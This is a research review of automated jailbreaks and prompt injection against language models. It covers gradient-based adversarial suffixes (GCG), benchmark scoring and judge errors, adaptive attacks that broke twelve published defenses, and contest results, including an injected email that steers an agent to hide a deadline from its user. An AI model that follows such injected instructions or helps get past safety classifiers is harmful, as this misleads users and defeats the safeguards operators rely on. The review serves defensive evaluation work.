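Most early jailbreaks were handwritten, and attempts to find them automatically had limited success. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) successfully adapted gradient-based search to text. Their method leaves a harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens that often looks like gibberish.

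The search needs a number to improve, so Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model starts its reply by agreeing to the request as a stand-in for harmfulness. A model that starts this way usually goes on to comply. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to suggest replacements for individual tokens. It tries some of these on the model, keeps the best and repeats. To find one string that works on many requests and models, it adds up the losses for all of them, much as Liu and colleagues had done with ensembles of image classifiers.

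When the attack had full access to Vicuna, an open model, a single string worked on 98% of 100 new requests, the same as the best earlier automatic method. On Llama 2, a Meta model with more safety training, a single string worked on 84%, compared with 35% for the earlier method.

The transfer results attracted more attention. Zou and colleagues developed strings on small open models and then tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests.

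| Target | Request alone | One string | Any of several strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the strings worked, so it measures an attacker with several tries. The tests also allowed PaLM 2 eight attempts at each prompt. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which fits the idea that attacks transfer between models that have learned similar things. As with attacks on images, the strings transferred less well when the search ran for too long.

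Later tests found much less transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the method on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, although OpenAI might have changed GPT-4 in the meantime. Among the open models, those whose safety training consisted only of imitating good answers were often vulnerable. On several models trained with human or AI preferences between answers, the strings had no measurable effect on average. Strings found on one version of Llama 2 did not even transfer reliably to a larger version of the same model.

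The gradient may also matter less than it first seemed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared GCG with a version that picks replacements at random, which did about as well on one model, Qwen. Automated attacks were also much weaker on a leading model, GPT-5. In one comparison of universal attacks, the best success rate was 45.2% on the small model Qwen3-4B and 4.7% on GPT-5.

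### How three benchmarks score success

By 2024, researchers measured jailbreaks in so many ways that they could hardly compare results. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found at least nine different setups in earlier papers. The maximum length of the model's response, a setting researchers had overlooked, could change the measured success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench fixes that length and provides 510 harmful behaviors to test, including 100 that ask for copyrighted text and 110 that come with an image. An attack produces N prompts x₁, …, x_N meant to bring about a behavior y, and its success rate is

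ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's response, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. For most behaviors, c is itself a language model. An attempt counts even if the content is wrong, so a model that writes broken spyware still fails the test. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its ability. The score measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, but not how much harm its answers could do.

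One study tested 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses. None of the attacks worked well against all the models, and each model was vulnerable to at least one of them. Within a family of models, larger ones were no more robust. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) later found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models, so the effect of size may depend on the attack and the models tested.

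HarmBench also introduced a form of adversarial training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against a model trained this way, compared with 31.8% against the smallest Llama 2 chat model. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently from GCG, much as image classifiers trained on one kind of attack had remained vulnerable to others.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's problem as

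find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where P is any prompt, LLM(P) is the model's response and G is a harmful goal. Compared with the problem that Szegedy and colleagues set out in 2013, the size of the change has disappeared, and a judge has replaced the wrong label.

The benchmark pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks which businesses have illegally misused donations. A defense that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests but fail the harmless ones. Chao and colleagues also run a leaderboard and publish the prompts used to produce its scores. They don't standardize the attack, as RobustBench does, because they expect researchers to adapt it to each defense.

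AgentDojo tests prompt injection and needs no judge. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated workplaces with tools for office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. In each one, they combined every task a user might set with every goal an attacker might have:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
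| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, ordinary code checks what has changed, for example whether money has gone to the attacker's account. The benchmark reports the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of cases where the attacker succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

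Interpreting a result requires all three figures. In 2024, the more capable agents were often easier to attack, partly because weak ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. When there was no attack, the best agents of the time completed less than 66% of the tasks. Attackers reached their goal in less than 25% of cases, and adding a separate injection detector reduced that rate to 8%.

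Code can check whether an attack succeeded because the attacker's goals are concrete, and someone has to write the code for each one. No similar check exists for whether an essay is harmful, so jailbreak researchers still depend on judges.

### Language models as judges

Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 prompts and responses. Three experts, who agreed with one another about 95% of the time, supplied the correct answers by majority vote.

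| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching of set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These errors may explain part of the disagreement over GCG's transfer. According to Meade and colleagues, Zou and colleagues had relied on matching phrases, which tends to exaggerate success. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, which tends to understate it. But a judge that catches four in ten harmful responses would not reduce a high success rate to zero, so transfer to the better-trained models must have been weak.

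Even the better judges may do worse on other data. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 responses that people had labeled. When three general chat models flagged a response as harmful, they were right 81% to 94% of the time (their precision), but they flagged only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses (their recall). Suppose 100 of 200 responses are harmful, so the true success rate is 50%, and two judges both have 90% precision. The judge with 65% recall would flag about 72 responses, giving a measured success rate of 36%, while the judge with 6% recall would flag about seven, giving a rate of 3%.

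*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. After attacks on four open models, human labelers reviewed 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. Using several judges together didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

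These figures look worse than a judge's everyday performance because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals and left the confusing cases. But researchers count jailbreaks by counting flagged responses, so false alarms inflate the result.

False alarms inflate the measured success rate most for attacks that make many attempts and stop at the first response the judge flags. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one of 500 harmless responses about 99% of the time. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They corrected the rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. To account for missed successes too, they would also have had to divide by the judge's recall.

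A defense can also benefit from a judge's mistakes. Rando and colleagues give the example of a defense that filters responses with a model similar to the judge. The defense may score almost perfectly because it blocks whatever the judge would have flagged, even though both models miss the same harmful responses.

### The case that the field is making no progress

Researchers studying attacks on image models had a precise problem, simple models and strong automatic attacks, yet had not solved the problem after ten years. With language models they have none of these advantages. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress, and that researchers might be unable to tell because their measurements are so poor.

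The paper accepts that attacks on real products are useful when they show a clear and immediate danger, even if nobody can define harm exactly. For research meant to improve scientific understanding, it recommends smaller, formal problems that play the role small perturbations played for images. It asks researchers to state which of these two purposes their work serves.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views, including that the problems are harder because they are finally realistic. Gilmer and colleagues had complained in 2018 that hardly any real attacker was bound by a perturbation budget, and work on jailbreaks has dropped the budget. This is a good point about relevance, since real attackers rarely seem to need gradients and any user can try the handwritten prompts that researchers now study. But a problem can be realistic without anyone making progress on it, and Rando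 and colleagues argue that researchers who can't solve a formal version have little hope of solving the full one.

Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier must apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole but never to a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so a developer can't easily list the outputs to forbid.

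The other two views can be checked against recent measurements. The first is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that average results may have improved while the worst case has hardly changed. The second is that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but worry that secrecy and complexity keep outsiders from testing them properly.

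### Twelve defenses retested

The evidence on defenses strongly supports the pessimists. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. It adapted existing kinds of attack to each defense and used plenty of computing power. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the one by Rando and colleagues.

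| Defense | What it does | Attacker's success after adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 100% |
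| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |

The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general algorithms that nobody had adapted to the defense. For instance, the attacks that come with AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign. Researchers testing image defenses had made the same mistake before 2018, and Nasr and colleagues think language-model defenses are tested less well than image defenses were a decade ago.

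They checked the successful attacks by hand, so faulty judges don't explain the results. But they didn't try to measure how much effort each attack took, and the tests differed between defenses, so the table doesn't rank the defenses. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

People also attacked some of the defenses in an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of test cases, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while one of the automatic methods succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors the humans, because many people were competing with a single program, but it still shows that a defense can survive an automatic attack and be easy to break.

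Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested SecAlign, an earlier relative of MetaSecAlign. Standard GCG rarely found a string that worked across many prompts, but a better-informed attack succeeded almost every time within five attempts. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes adaptive tests as a prerequisite for credible claims about language models, so evaluation habits may be changing. However, researchers who work on images made the same change and still published defenses that others soon broke.

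### What public contests found

Contests test whole models instead of added defenses, and their results are more mixed. In a 2025 contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. When the organizers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models broke nearly every rule within ten tries. This is consistent with the 3.4% figure, which includes the failed attempts people made before finding an attack that worked.

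*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest focused on prompt injection, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarize urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent take the harmful action without revealing the attack in its final reply.

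Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of about 3.2%. That is close to the 2025 figure, but the contests had different models, tasks and rules, so the similarity is weak evidence about progress. The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and about 12.8% of submissions succeeded.

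The results for individual scenarios are more informative about the worst case. Attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, an average of more than 300 per scenario, so it withstood a fair amount of effort in the other 24. Rando and colleagues are right that none of these models was secure, but failing in about a third of the scenarios rather than all of them is a real improvement.

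It is less clear that newer models are generally better. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. However, some of these attacks had been developed on the older model and none on the newer one, which makes the newer one look better. Across the 13 models in the contest, general ability was only weakly related to robustness, and the relationship could easily be due to chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. All of these models have since been overtaken, so the figures don't show how today's best models would do.

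In the replays, attacks also transferred mostly from more robust models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attacker may therefore do best to develop attacks on the most robust model available, much as adversarially trained image classifiers turned out to be good surrogates.

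The contest gave attackers advantages they would rarely have in practice. They could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn, and a real attacker might be able to react to the agent's replies. If the 0.5% success rate held outside the contest, an attacker who sent 10,000 malicious emails to different agents could still expect about 50 successes.

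### Can layers of safeguards make up for weak models?

Commercial developers increasingly rely on safeguards beyond the model's own training. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5.1 is for approved users, while Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, including classifiers that block risky exchanges. The company reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

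That is encouraging, but the developer is reporting that it has not found something, and researchers who tested image defenses often reported similar results before someone else broke the defenses. Anthropic says that the classifiers also block some harmless requests, because it chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. They block fewer of these requests than the previous version's classifiers did at launch.

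Adding more detectors doesn't remove the basic weakness, since each one is a model that an attacker can try to fool. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several detectors. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend a different kind of layer, which restricts what an agent can do and prevents untrusted text from determining its actions. An agent without permission to make payments can't send money to an attacker, even if a malicious email fools it, but the restriction also makes the agent less useful because it can't pay the user's bills.
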